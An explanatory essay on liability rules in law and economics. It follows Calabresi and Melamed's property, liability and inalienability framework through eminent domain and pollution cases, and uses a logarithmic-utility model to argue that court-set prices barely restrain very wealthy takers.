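# Very Rich Takers and Liability Rules: Can Wealth Buy Any Right at a Court-Set Price?

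## What is a take-and-pay rule?

A take-and-pay rule is a legal rule that lets one party take or destroy another party's right without consent, provided the taker pays a price that a court or other official body sets. Governments use one when they acquire land for a road from owners who don't want to sell. One also applies when a driver carelessly injures a pedestrian and owes compensation, though the two never agreed on the sum beforehand.

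Legal scholars call take-and-pay rules "liability rules". The term comes from a scheme that Calabresi and Melamed (1972) set out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, count the article among the most influential legal essays of the twentieth century.

### Three ways to protect a right

The scheme starts with the entitlement, a legal right to have, use or be free from something, which the state will enforce. If one neighbour wants to play loud music and the other wants quiet, the state has to decide which of them has the right. If it doesn't, the stronger neighbour wins. The state must also decide what other people have to do if they want the right for themselves.

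Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. The holder can refuse any offer, and no official has to work out what the right is worth. Krauss (1998), in *Property Rules v. Liability Rules*, gives the example of Jill, who hears that Jack plans to take her car. She can usually get an injunction, a court order forbidding him to take it. If Jack takes the car anyway, a court can order him to return it and punish him, even if he would get more use out of it than Jill.

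Under a liability rule, the holder of a right cannot refuse to give it up. Anyone the rule allows to take the right may do so by paying a price set by a court, even if the holder would have asked for more. An inalienability rule, by contrast, forbids a transfer even between willing parties. In the United States, for example, a citizen cannot sell her vote.

One piece of property can fall under all three rules. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a house owned by a man they call Taney. If his neighbour Marshall wants the house, he must persuade Taney to sell, so a property rule protects it. The government can take the house by eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use on payment of compensation, so against the government Taney has only the protection of a liability rule. While Taney is drunk, he cannot make a valid sale even if he wants to, so the house is temporarily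 inalienable. Which rule applies therefore depends on who wants the house and how they go about getting it.

### Why drop the need for consent?

Property rules are appealing because a buyer and a seller who both agree to a deal presumably each expect to be better off. Calabresi and Melamed use a hypothetical park to explain why a legal system would allow a transfer without the owner's consent.

A tract of land called Guidacres belongs to 1,000 people, who own one parcel each. Every owner has a minimum price of $8,000, the lowest sum for which he or she would willingly sell. The neighbouring town has 100,000 citizens who would like a park there, and each has a willingness to pay of $100. Willingness to pay is the most a party would give for something, and it depends on how rich the party is as well as on how much it wants the thing. The citizens together would pay $10,000,000 and the owners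 together would accept $8,000,000, so a park would create a gain of $2,000,000 for the two sides to share.

Yet the sale may never happen. The town needs every parcel, and the owners can guess that it has money to spare. Suppose 200 of them ask for $20,000 each, while the other 800 ask for only $8,000. The total is $10,400,000, which is more than the park is worth to the town, so the deal fails. Those 200 owners are holdouts, meaning they refuse a price they would privately accept because they hope for a larger share of the gain. The town has no way to tell a holdout from an owner who really does love the land.

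An official price removes the block. Suppose a public body values the parcels at $9,000 each and the law requires the owners to sell at that price. The town pays $9,000,000, each owner receives $1,000 more than his or her minimum price, and the townspeople keep a gain of $1,000,000. Any price between $8,000 and $10,000 would leave both sides better off. At $7,000 the town would still build its park, but the owners would bear part of its cost, so it matters a good deal whether the officials set the price accurately.

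Buyers can also prevent the bargain. A citizen who would pay $100 for a park may claim not to care about parks, expecting others to pay for one that everybody can use. Calabresi and Melamed call such people freeloaders, and the remedy is again compulsion, in the form of a tax on those who benefit. They admit that private bargaining could sometimes overcome both difficulties. In their example, it might cost $1,000,000 to keep non-payers out of the park and another $500,000, spent on advertising and cocktail parties, to persuade the owners to name honest prices. The park would still be worth building, with $500,000 of the gain left over. But if officials could make the valuations for less than $1,500,000, the town would have wasted money on bargaining.

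Accidents give a different reason why courts have to set the price. A driver does not know in advance whom she might hit, so she cannot negotiate for the right to injure that person. If the law required her to, nobody could drive. Negotiating afterwards would not work either, because a person who has lost a leg can always say, believably, that he would never have sold it.

### Who sets the price, and what it leaves out

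In the United States, appraisers, judges and juries usually set the price. One example is the Supreme Court case *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). In November 1942 the Army took over a family laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. Appraisers appointed by the local federal court put the fair rent at $74,940 a year. Both sides appealed, and a jury settled on $70,000 a year, plus $45,776.03 for damage to the plant. The Supreme Court acknowledged that when no voluntary sale has taken place, the price can only be "a guess, as well informed as possible" about what such a sale would have brought.

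Courts normally try to estimate fair market value, what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the Supreme Court described this as the default measure in eminent domain, though not the only one. *Pung* itself was an exception. A Michigan county auctioned a family's home over $2,241.93 in unpaid property tax. The house had an assessed value of $194,400 and sold for $76,008, and the justices held that the auction price was the right baseline as long as the county had conducted the sale fairly. They reasoned in part that owners can generally avoid a tax sale, while someone whose house stands in the path of a new road can't avoid losing it.

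Courts prefer market value because they can check it against records of other people's sales. They have no such record of how much an owner values her own property, and an owner who knew she would be paid her own estimate would have a reason to inflate it. Calabresi and Melamed mention a system in which people declare the value of their property, pay tax on that amount, and receive the same amount if someone takes it. They doubt that this would work well if anyone could take property at will, since people would have to put a price on everything they own.

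So the court-set price can fall short of the holder's minimum price. Calabresi and Melamed return to Taney, who says his land is worth $12,000 to him although several neighbours have sold identical tracts for $10,000. He may be holding out for more money or he may be attached to the place, and no official can tell which. If he is sincere and the price is $10,000, he loses $2,000 of value without compensation. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledge that the price can also be too high. Krauss gives a reason to expect that it usually is not: someone who could have sold at the market price and chose not to presumably values the property at more than that. This argument is strong for a home but much weaker for goods in a warehouse that the owner was about to sell.

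Lee (2016) describes a well-established consensus that market value systematically underpays owners. Lee calls the unpaid part the "subjective premium", such as the value a mother places on her memories of the house where her children grew up. Somin (2026) agrees in *Fair Market Value Compensation for Takings is Often too Little, not too Much*, and thinks this underpayment counts against the Pung decision, which permits payment even below market value.

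The market value of a property can be far below what its owner asks for. In 1970 the federal government set out to acquire three nonprofit summer camps on the Delaware River from a Lutheran church body and offered $485,400. The church asked for about $5.8 million, the cost of building equivalent camps elsewhere. That cost was high because new camps would have to meet regulations from which the old ones were exempt. A jury awarded $740,000 as the market value, and in 1979 the Supreme Court held that this was enough, even if the church could not go on running camps with it. Because the $5.8 million was a demand in a lawsuit, it may well have been more than the lowest price the church would have accepted. But the Court acknowledged that market value leaves out what a property is worth to an owner with a special use for it, a loss the justices had called "part of the burden of common citizenship"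 in the laundry case.

In the same case, they also refused to measure compensation by what the taker gains. A taker who badly wants the property, or could easily afford to pay more, therefore pays the same price as any other taker.

A price set too low short-changes the holder and encourages takings that should not happen. In Krauss's example, a factory could stop polluting for $100,000, and its pollution does $120,000 of harm to a neighbour. A judge who overlooks what the land means to the neighbour sets damages at $90,000. The factory's owner saves $10,000 by paying and continuing to pollute, although stopping would have cost less than the harm. Under a property rule, the two parties would probably have reached the better result by bargaining. Bargaining might have failed if there were thousands of neighbours, which is why few economists would give up liability rules altogether.

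### Who may take, and for what

Most take-and-pay rules apply only to certain takers, purposes, or kinds of harm, so they do not create a general right to take things and pay later.

Only governments and the companies to which they delegate the power, such as gas pipeline developers, can use eminent domain. Law360's *Justices Signal Support For Feds In Pipeline Payout Fight* covers a Supreme Court argument over whether federal or state law determines what these developers owe landowners. The taking must also serve a public use, such as a park or a railway. In accident law, Kennedy and Fisher point out that a driver may in effect override a pedestrian's right to bodily safety through negligence, on paying damages, but may not do so deliberately. Someone who deliberately drives at a pedestrian faces prison even if he offers to pay.

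Property rules protect most ordinary possessions, and the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whose argument Kennedy and Fisher summarise, give practical reasons for this. If anyone could take a car by paying its official value, the owner could take it back on the same terms, and the two might keep doing this for ever. An owner who valued the car above the official figure would have to pay off every possible taker or spend money on locks and hiding places. Calabresi and Melamed add that a thief, unlike a careless driver, knows what he wants and who has it, so he could have made an offer. A billionaire who wants a neighbour's house also knows whom to approach, and has to make the neighbour an offer.

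### Takers who cannot pay and takers who always can

Even where a take-and-pay rule applies, it works as intended only if the taker weighs the price before taking. A factory owner who expects to pay for all the damage from her smoke will pollute only when polluting is worth more to her than the damage costs. This assumes that she has the money and would care about losing it.

Some takers cannot pay the court-set price. In a footnote on theft, Calabresi and Melamed observe that a thief very often cannot pay the official value of what he stole, and that his lack of money is probably why he stole it. If the state still insisted on a liability rule, it would have to compensate the victim out of public funds. The thief would pay nothing and would have little reason not to steal again. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, meaning that he is too poor to pay the compensation he owes and so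 is not deterred by it.

At the other end of the scale, the victim of a very rich taker seems much better off because he is compensated in full. But the price may affect the two kinds of taker more similarly than it seems. If a court sets the price of Taney's land at $10,000, a small developer might think twice, while someone with billions would hardly notice the sum. Under a property rule, the rich can also outbid everyone else, but Taney can refuse to sell, and if he wants $12,000, or a million, they must pay it or go without. A liability rule lets them take the land for $10,000 without his consent.

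An extremely wealthy actor could pay every court-set price. Wherever the law let it take property, owners would lose that property whether or not they wanted to sell, often for less than they would have asked. Rules meant to get parks built and accident victims paid might then let the actor acquire almost anything it wanted.

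## What did Calabresi and Melamed say about the distribution of wealth?

Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of wealth as one of the main grounds on which a society decides who should have a right, alongside economic efficiency and a small leftover category of "other justice reasons". When they connect wealth to liability rules, they mostly discuss how the price a court sets can help the poor. They do not argue that liability rules let the rich take whatever they want, so anyone who worries about a very rich taker has to piece that argument together from other parts of the article, several of them footnotes.

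### Might makes right

Calabresi and Melamed write at the start of the article that "might makes right" unless the state chooses between people who want incompatible things. In their example, Marshall is bigger than Taney, so he can take a cabbage from Taney's patch unless the state intervenes. Declaring that the cabbages belong to everyone would not help Taney without state enforcement, because Marshall could still keep him away from them.

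In note 5, Calabresi and Melamed explain that "bigger" refers to the sum of a person's resources, not just physical size. If Marshall's gang has more brains and muscle than Taney's, it gets the cabbages. The note doesn't mention money, but money can pay for guards and allies, so a billionaire in a lawless place would be very big in this sense.

On this account, legal rights exist partly to stop the person with the most resources from winning automatically. A rule that lets people take things and pay for them restores some of the advantage of one of those resources, money. Calabresi and Melamed do not draw that conclusion, and Marshall's case is different because he paid nothing for the cabbage.

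Calabresi and Melamed consider a more cynical view, that the state is just the largest gang and its laws are what that gang wants. They find this implausible because the state decides too many issues in response to too many different coalitions. That seems a fair answer for a society in which power is spread around, but it would be weaker if a single actor could sway most of the coalitions.

### How a right makes its holder richer

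Suppose that Taney likes noise and his neighbour Marshall likes silence. If the law entitles Taney to make noise, Marshall has to pay him to be quiet. Taney is then richer, and Marshall poorer, than if the law had entitled Marshall to silence. By deciding who has to pay whom, the state changes the distribution of wealth even before anyone pays.

The distribution of wealth complicates the idea of an efficient result. Calabresi and Melamed call an allocation efficient if no change would help the winners enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient result whoever had the right at the start. Calabresi and Melamed agree, but point out that the efficient result can differ depending on who starts with the right.

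They give no figures, so suppose Taney would pay up to $500 for the right to make noise and, if he already had it, would not sell it for less than $600. Marshall has little money and could pay only $300 for the right to silence, but if he already had it, he would want at least $800 to give it up. If the law gives Taney the right to make noise, Marshall's $300 is too little to buy it, and the noise goes on. If the law gives Marshall the right to silence, Taney's $500 is also too little, and the street stays quiet. No trade could improve on either outcome, so both are efficient.

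If Marshall were instead rich enough to pay $700, he could buy silence even where Taney has the right to make noise, although he would dislike noise no more than before. Each distribution of wealth therefore has its own efficient outcomes. In another footnote, Calabresi and Melamed warn against assuming that an efficient outcome is better than an inefficient one under a different distribution. On this view, the fact that a rich buyer would pay more than anyone else for a piece of land does not settle whether he ought to have it.

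Calabresi and Melamed think it close to impossible for a society to avoid the problem by making everyone equally wealthy. If a government gives every citizen the same sum of money and also the right to make noise, the would-be noisemaker is immediately better off than the hermit who loves silence. If people may keep what they earn by being clever, the clever do better than they would in a society that shares everything according to need. Good-looking people are better off with a right to bodily integrity than in a society where everyone may make use of everyone else's beauty.

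Perfect equality would require either a population of identical people, which Calabresi and Melamed call "ridiculous, even granting cloning", or a tax on every right equal to the benefit its holder gets from it. To set the tax, the government would have to know everyone's tastes. A society therefore has to choose its entitlements by some other standard. It can still prefer more equality to less, and they list this among the preferences societies actually have. Others are a preference for one caste over another, the belief that rewarding producers makes everyone better off in the end, and the view that lovers of silence are worthier people.

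Whether the state sells a right or gives it away also affects the distribution of wealth. It could leave everyone free of military service and pay volunteers to join, or it could conscript everyone and let people buy their way out. Calabresi and Melamed caution in note 23 that giving a right away isn't always progressive, because people who want the opposite then have to pay for it. The effect depends on whether the rich or the poor want the right more.

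### Goods that wealth should not decide

The second distributional concern is with particular goods, called merit goods, that a society wants people to have whatever their wealth. Calabresi and Melamed mention education, clothes and bodily integrity. The economist Richard Musgrave had introduced the idea in the 1950s. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Calabresi on Merit Goods*, thinks it probably reached the article through a seminar that Musgrave and Calabresi taught at Harvard in the spring of 1970, with Melamed as one of the students.

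A society that wants everyone to have such a good will probably start by giving people a right to it. If it considers the good essential regardless of what the individual wants, it will also forbid people to sell it. A milder preference may not justify a ban, but where selling is difficult and expensive, most people will keep what the law first gave them, so granting the right has nearly the same effect as a ban.

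Calabresi and Melamed discuss rich buyers briefly. In one footnote, they ask why governments give citizens votes instead of the money that votes might be worth to them. One reason is that nobody can put a price on the future benefits of voting. This doesn't explain why citizens are forbidden to sell their votes afterwards, so they suggest that a vote's value to one citizen may depend on another not having more votes. Another footnote concerns a man who would accept a one-in-three risk of losing his heart to a rich transplant patient for enough money. The law forbids the deal, but Calabresi and Melamed leave open whether it does so to protect the seller, to spare other people's feelings or for distributional reasons.

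In both examples the seller is willing, so a property rule would not stop the rich buyer, but an inalienability rule would. Calabresi and Melamed suspect, however, that some inalienability rules also serve the rich. Planners may preserve open space in the name of the poor but in fact make suburban housing more expensive, which benefits the people who already live there. A town might also forbid its citizens to sell their right to clean water, supposedly for their own good, when the effect could be to preserve a beautiful resort for the very wealthy and put the townspeople out of work.

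### The factory and its wealthy neighbours

Calabresi and Melamed are much more hopeful about helping the poor when they discuss liability rules. They think societies often choose a liability rule because it combines efficiency with a distribution that would be hard to achieve under a property rule. More often still, they say, a society adopts the rule for efficiency and then adjusts the price to favour whomever it wants to help. They believe compensation for accidents and eminent domain has clearly varied in this way, although they offer no data.

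Their main example is a factory that burns cheap coal. Its smoke drifts over a very wealthy part of town, but the factory employs many low-paid workers and makes a product that mostly poor people buy. Calabresi and Melamed assume that society wants wealth to be more equal. The law could deal with the smoke in four ways.

| Rule | Who has the right | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| One | The homeowners, under a property rule | The factory must stop polluting unless the homeowners agree to a price |
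| Two | The homeowners, under a liability rule | The factory may pollute if it pays damages set by a court |
| Three | The factory, under a property rule | The homeowners must live with the smoke unless the factory agrees to a price |
| Four | The factory, under a liability rule | The homeowners may stop the smoke if they pay the factory compensation set by an official body |

The original again gives no figures, so suppose the smoke does $300,000 of harm a year and cleaner coal would cost the factory an extra $200,000. Stopping the smoke is then efficient, but somebody has to bear the cost.

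Under rule one, a court issues an injunction and the factory buys cleaner coal. The extra $200,000 may lead to lost jobs for the workers and higher prices for the customers, and Calabresi and Melamed call the effect on distribution "disastrous". The injunction could also be a mistake. If cleaner coal actually cost $400,000, it would be efficient for the smoke to continue, but the factory would have to buy every homeowner's consent, and a few holdouts could prevent that.

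Rule two corrects for such mistakes. A factory that has to pay $300,000 in damages will switch if the coal costs $200,000 and keep polluting if it costs $400,000, and both choices are efficient. But the factory pays either way and may have to cut production or close, so the poor can lose as much as they would under rule one.

Rule three protects the workers' income, because the factory can carry on as before. The homeowners would gain by paying it, say, $250,000 to change its coal. But there may be too many of them to organise, and each has a reason to let the others pay. If they can't unite, the smoke continues and the town wastes $100,000 a year.

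Under rule four, the homeowners can force the factory to use better coal but must pay the extra cost of $200,000, with each household contributing in proportion to its benefit. The homeowners gain $100,000 and the factory is no worse off, so it has no reason to lay off workers. If the better coal cost an extra $400,000, the homeowners would put up with the smoke. Calabresi and Melamed prefer rule four here because it is the only rule that is both efficient and good for the poor in this example. It also seems fair if the factory was there before the expensive houses.

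Here, the takers are the rich homeowners, who override the factory's right without its consent, at a price set by officials. This protects the poor because the homeowners have to pay and the factory stays open. But the money goes to the factory, not to its workers. If the homeowners could pay to close the factory, its owner would receive compensation while the workers might receive nothing.

The Arizona Supreme Court ordered something much like this in *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* in 1972, at almost the same time as the article appeared. As Kennedy and Fisher describe the case, a developer had built a retirement community towards an existing cattle feedlot and then complained of the flies and the smell. The court shut the feedlot down but made the developer pay a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or closing it. In *Neologisms Revisited*, Calabresi (2005) recalls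 writing to the judge that he wished the opinion had come out in time for him to cite it, and the judge replying that he wished he had had the article to rely on.

Calabresi and Melamed don't recommend rule four for every case. They say they could construct an equally good example for any of the rules. If the homeowners were poor and the factory belonged to a billionaire who made luxury goods, rule two would look much better. Kennedy and Fisher take the general point to be that, where bargaining is too expensive, the choice between rules two and four might depend on which side is more deserving or, perhaps, wealthier.

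Rule four is also hard to administer because a court would have to divide the bill among thousands of households, including some that deny they benefit. Calabresi and Melamed therefore expect legislatures and other political bodies to use it more often than judges do.

### Changing the price to help the poor

A society can redistribute wealth through its choice of rule and also through the price it sets. In note 61, Calabresi and Melamed consider pollution victims who are poor. Under rule two, a society that wanted more equality could deliberately raise their damages, perhaps from $300,000 to $400,000 in the example above. Under rule four, the victims compensate the factory's owners, so the society could lower that compensation instead.

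In the second case, a poor taker gets a discount. The same reasoning would seem to support charging a rich taker more, but Calabresi and Melamed are thinking about poor victims and do not propose that.

Setting damages above the harm can be inefficient. Suppose that the factory's smoke does $300,000 of harm and cleaner coal costs $350,000. If damages are $400,000, the factory will buy the coal, even though it costs more than the harm. Calabresi and Melamed accept that a society might do this kind of thing "without any regard for economic efficiency".

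They also warn that ad hoc decisions are troublesome, especially when a court uses a dispute between two parties to deal with a much wider problem of distribution. A poor family downwind of the factory might receive a generous award, while an equally poor family across town gets nothing because nobody has polluted its air. Calabresi and Melamed still think that a society may sometimes achieve its distributional aims better this way than any other, and they cite work suggesting that systematic programmes can waste more resources than case-by-case decisions.

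### Why a thief may not simply pay

Calabresi and Melamed's most useful passage on rich takers is about theft. They report that beginning law students sometimes ask why a court shouldn't simply charge a robber the value of what he stole. If the robber is willing to pay that much, the students suggest, perhaps the thing has gone to the person who values it most.

Calabresi and Melamed say they would want a heavier penalty for theft than compensation even if the police caught every thief every time. A simpler reason for a heavier penalty is that the police do not catch every thief. If a thief steals paintings worth $10,000 each and gets caught one time in four, he would have to pay $40,000 each time he is caught for theft to cost him, on average, what it costs his victims.

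Their reason is that the official value is only an approximation. A thief who willingly pays $10,000 for a painting shows that it is worth at least that much to him, but not that it is worth more to him than to the owner, who may have wanted $15,000. If courts always charged only the official value, every property rule would become a liability rule, and many things would pass to people who valued them less than their owners did.

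The law therefore adds an extra penalty, which Calabresi and Melamed call an "undefinable kicker". It represents society's need to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like. They would impose it even if the court knew exactly what the stolen thing was worth and the thief, once caught, was ready to pay. Under their account of theft, a rich taker who can afford the official price is no more entitled to take a thing that a property rule protects than a poor one, who usually can't pay.

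The answer is incomplete, because Calabresi and Melamed do not say how large the penalty should be. Someone rich enough might treat a purely monetary penalty as part of the price. Calabresi and Melamed have criminal sanctions in mind, which can include prison, but in note 72 they admit that they have not discussed how such sanctions relate to the distribution of wealth. They write that one might ask whether the severity of a sanction should depend on the wealth of the criminal or of the victim, and they call this a fruitful subject beyond the scope of the article.

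Calabresi and Melamed are firmer about deliberate takings. Where the two sides could have bargained, or where it is clear who could avoid the harm most cheaply, they see no efficiency reason to let anyone deliberately take a right and pay for it afterwards. They say courts should then use property rules, backed by injunctions or criminal punishment. This reasoning applies to a billionaire who wants a particular house.

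It does not cover every deliberate taking. A polluter usually knows what it is doing and often knows whom it will hurt, yet Calabresi and Melamed accept a liability rule for pollution when there are too many victims to bargain with. In their example of a town that wanted a park, the same difficulty justified forcing landowners to sell. By this logic, a buyer who wants a thousand houses has a better efficiency argument for forcing the owners to sell than a buyer who wants one. That result is uncomfortable if only the very rich can afford a thousand houses, and Calabresi and Melamed do not discuss it.

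However, they do not think that every taker who can't bargain should pay only the ordinary price. Note 71 describes a landowner who sets a spring gun to kill or maim trespassers. He can't negotiate with his victims because he doesn't know who they will be. Calabresi and Melamed still defend criminal punishment and extra damages, assuming that the gun does more harm than good when all the harm is counted. Since no court can measure that harm exactly, they would rather set the sum too high than too low. They add that deliberate harm may also hurt more, because a person whose car is wrecked on purpose knows that the loss was avoidable.

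### Calabresi's later views

Kennedy and Fisher write that, to Calabresi's dismay, most of the scholars who tried to improve on the article asked only which rules were most efficient. Calabresi continued to write about distribution. In his 2005 remarks, he listed "distributional equity" as one of four possible functions of accident law, along with reducing the cost of accidents, spreading losses among people and over time, and keeping down the cost of running the system.

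In *A Broader View of the Cathedral*, Calabresi (2014) argues that in practice a society sometimes makes the court-set price low because it wants certain rights to change hands more easily, or high because it wants the reverse. He wants to correct the belief that the price is always meant to imitate what a market would have produced, a belief he thinks he may have helped create.

Calabresi's example of a low price comes from his own family. According to family legend, his great-uncle kept valuable land outside Bologna as farmland instead of selling it to developers. When the authorities took the land for an airport, they paid only its value as farmland. His great-uncle, an economist, thought this showed a failure to understand economics. Calabresi says he may have been right, but suggests that a society might choose such a rule to discourage people from holding land for "lordly" uses. In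 this example, the liability rule worked against a large landowner, and the taker was the state.

By contrast, Calabresi writes, when a society does not want a right to change hands merely because the taker is willing to pay the market price, it can set a higher price by imposing very large extra damages, without formally forbidding the taking. These damages act somewhat like the extra penalty for theft, but are part of the liability rule. He stresses that he is describing what societies do, and that their choices may be good or bad.

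In his 2016 book, *The Future of Law & Economics*, Calabresi returned to merit goods and rich buyers. Desmarais-Tremblay quotes him as saying that "the capacity of the rich to outbid the poor" makes an ordinary market unacceptable for some goods. Examples include body parts and a basic level of housing, food and education. His concern is with markets, in which the rich still need a willing seller. According to a review for the Cato Institute, he proposes a mixture of "modified market structures" and "modified command structures". He also thinks that people will tolerate much more inequality in general if wealth does not decide who gets these goods.

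Desmarais-Tremblay finds the theory too loose. Calabresi counts people's distress at seeing the rich outbid the poor as a cost, like any other harm to third parties. But many things distress people, and most of them do not call for public action. When asked at a 2018 workshop on the book which of these moral costs should count, Calabresi answered that it was ultimately a "political decision".

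## Why does the same price weigh less on a very rich taker?

Under a take-and-pay rule, the taker takes a thing when he is willing to pay more than the court-set price. Calabresi and Melamed observed that willingness to pay may depend on wealth, but they did not work out how much difference a very large fortune would make. A simple model suggests that the difference is enormous, at least when the taker wants the thing for its own sake and not for profit.

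### One house and two takers

Economists use the word utility for how well off a person is by his own judgment. They often assume that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Under that assumption, going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much utility as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

Suppose that a taker has wealth W and that a certain house would add a benefit b to his utility. If he pays a price p for it, his utility changes from ln(W) to ln(W − p) + b. The most he would pay is the price that leaves him exactly as well off as before:

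ln(W − p) + b = ln(W), which gives p = W(1 − e^(−b))

Here b measures how much the taker wants the house. For any given b, the amount he is willing to pay is proportional to his wealth. Someone with 100,000 times as much money who wanted the house equally would pay 100,000 times as much for it.

Suppose a court prices a house at $400,000 and its owner would not sell for less than $500,000. One possible taker has $1 million and another has $100 billion.

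| | Taker with $1 million | Taker with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Court-set price as a share of wealth | 40% | 0.0004% |
| Benefit needed to take at $400,000 | 0.51 | 0.000004 |
| Benefit needed to take at $500,000 | 0.69 | 0.000005 |

The millionaire takes the house only if it would benefit him at least as much as a rise in his wealth from $600,000 to $1 million. The richer taker needs a benefit of only 0.000004, which is about 128,000 times smaller. The millionaire would pay only about $4 for a benefit that small, yet it is enough for the richer man to take the owner's home. The benefits they need differ by a larger factor than their wealth does because the price would use up much of the millionaire's fortune, and each dollar he gives up hurts more than the last.

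Valuing houses more accurately would not solve the problem, as the bottom row shows. If the court charged the owner's true minimum price of $500,000, the millionaire would need a noticeably stronger reason to take the house, but the richer taker would still need almost no reason.

These figures are only as reliable as the logarithmic model behind them. *Is Efficiency Biased?* (Liscow 2018) describes the model as a standard assumption in public finance economics, with some support from surveys of income and happiness. Such surveys provide little evidence about people with $100 billion. The paper also cites an analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency in which willingness to pay to avoid a risk of death rose by 70 to 110 per cent when income doubled. The logarithmic model predicts 100 per cent, so it is at least roughly right for ordinary incomes.

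A rich taker may also benefit less from the house, since he probably has several already. According to Liscow, willingness to pay for a good rises with income if extra money loses its value to a person faster than the good does. A few goods don't meet this condition. For example, rich people may be willing to pay less than poor people for a better bus service because they have cars. But to cancel the effect of wealth in the example of the house, the house would have to be worth about 128,000 times less to the richer man than to the millionaire.

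### Takers who only want the profit

Wealth makes much less difference when the taker wants money. Liscow compares laundromat owners with homeowners who live with a factory's smoke. A laundromat needs a $10,000 air purifier to get its clothes clean. Its owner would pay up to $10,000 to be rid of the smoke, whether she is rich or poor, because a dollar of profit is worth a dollar to anyone. A rich homeowner might also pay $10,000 for clean air, but a poor one might pay only $2,500, even if the smoke makes both equally ill.

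Takers differ in the same way. A company that wanted the $400,000 house only to turn the plot into a car park, and expected to make $350,000 from it, would leave the house alone whether it had $1 million or $100 billion.

Risk is an exception, as Liscow acknowledges. Suppose the car park is equally likely to bring in $1 million or nothing, so that on average it earns $100,000 more than the house costs. In the logarithmic model, a person with $1 million would turn this gamble down because losing $400,000 would hurt too much, while a person with $100 billion would accept it. A rich taker can therefore afford to take property on speculation. But a court-set price still restrains him when he wants profit, though barely when he wants a view, a monument or a rival's land.

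### What the owner loses

When someone takes the house for $400,000, the owner loses $100,000, because she would not have sold it for less than $500,000. *Instrumental Theories of Compensation* (Craswell 2003) cites the view of Richard Posner, a judge and leading advocate of the economic analysis of law, that the extra value she places on the house counts like any other value.

The owner's other loss is a share of what the taker gains. Suppose the richer man values the house at $50 million because it stands in the middle of an estate he is assembling. If he needed the owner's consent, the two of them would have $49.5 million of gain to divide, the difference between his value and hers. An even split would give her a price of

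$500,000 + ½ × ($50,000,000 − $500,000) = $25,250,000

Under the take-and-pay rule she gets $400,000, which is $24.85 million less than under the bargain. Only $100,000 of that difference comes from the low valuation. The other $24.75 million is her half of the gain, which she would lose even if the court knew her minimum price exactly and made the taker pay it.

The $100,000 shortfall is the same whoever takes the house, but the lost share of the gain tends to grow with the taker's wealth. In the model, a person with $100 billion who would pay $50 million for a house gets a benefit of about 0.0005 from it. A millionaire who wanted the house just as much would pay $500, so the owner would have no large gain to share.

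The even split is an assumption. The owner might get $40 million if the taker were impatient, or little more than $500,000 if he bought through an agent and she never learned who he was. If ten other houses would suit him just as well, competition among their owners would keep the price down. The lost share is therefore large mainly when a rich taker wants something that only one owner can supply.

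### Does full compensation answer the complaint?

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks why a legal system should ever forbid an act if its victims receive full compensation. He defines full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the other person had not acted. An owner who receives exactly $500,000 for her house is fully compensated in this sense. She would have accepted that sum from a buyer, so it seems odd for her to object when a court orders the payment.

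The objection is right about the holder's level of welfare. Coleman and Kraus (1986) point out in *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights* that a forced transfer can count as an improvement for both sides, in the economist's sense, if the damages equal the holder's loss. If the damages are lower, the thing may still end up with the person who would pay most for it, but part of the taker's gain comes at the holder's expense.

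Market value usually doesn't cover the holder's whole loss, though the shortfall may be smaller than critics suppose. Garnett argues in *The Neglected Political Economy of Eminent Domain* that scholars have looked too much at what the US Constitution requires and too little at what officials do. Officials may avoid property that people are especially attached to. For example, she discusses evidence that planners rerouted Chicago's freeways in the 1950s to avoid Catholic churches. But a private taker who wanted a particular church's site would have less reason to avoid it than a city, which has to worry about voters.

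Even exact compensation gives the whole gain to the taker. In the example, he is $49.5 million better off in money terms, and the owner is no better or worse off than before. She has no grounds for complaint if she owned only the value of the house, because she has that value back. But if she also owned the power to refuse, the taker has taken something worth up to $49.5 million to him without paying for it.

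A defender of the rule could reasonably object to giving the owner half, since she did nothing to earn $24.75 million and only happened to have a house that a very rich man wanted. But this does not justify giving him all of it, because in the model his $50 million valuation reflects the size of his fortune more than the strength of his desire.

Coleman and Kraus describe a classical liberal view on which a right gives its holder control over some sphere of decisions. On that view, a rule that lets other people decide and pay afterwards may protect the value of an owner's property but not her right to it. They don't accept this view as it stands, and argue that property rules and liability rules help define what a right contains. The choice between the rules, they argue, depends on what a society wants its rights to achieve. So the idea of a right does not by itself settle whether an owner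 should be able to refuse a billionaire.

Nozick objects that a system of taking and paying uses people as means. He also gives a more practical reason to care about control, which is that knowing others may upset their plans at any time burdens people. That burden should be greater when others need less reason to take. An owner who knows that only a person with a pressing need would pay $400,000 for her house can probably plant an orchard. She has less reason to plant one if someone is rich enough to pay that price for a benefit as small as one a millionaire would buy for $4.

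### Would the rich buyer get the house anyway?

Rich people can still buy things under a property rule. If the owner would accept $500,000 for the house and the taker would pay $50 million, they will very likely agree on a price, and the taker will have the house under either rule. Liscow retells an example the philosopher Ronald Dworkin used to show the effect of wealth. Derek is poor and loves his book, but he needs money and would sell it for $2. Amartya is rich and only mildly interested in the book, but would pay $3. As Liscow notes, in many markets the two would already have traded.

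The objection is therefore right that the same person often ends up with the thing whether or not consent is required, but requiring consent changes what the holder receives. If Amartya has to ask, Derek gets at least $2 and perhaps $2.90. If Amartya can take the book at a court-set price of $1, Derek loses a book he loves and cannot replace it with the money. Poverty still weakens Derek's position when he can refuse, because it is why he would settle for $2, but he does not also have to accept someone else's estimate of what the book is worth.

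The power to refuse helps even an owner who intends to sell. She can ask to stay until her children finish school, or insist that the buyer keep the garden. If the buyer could take the house for $400,000, he would have little reason to agree to either. They might still negotiate, but he would have no reason to offer much more than the court-set price plus his legal costs.

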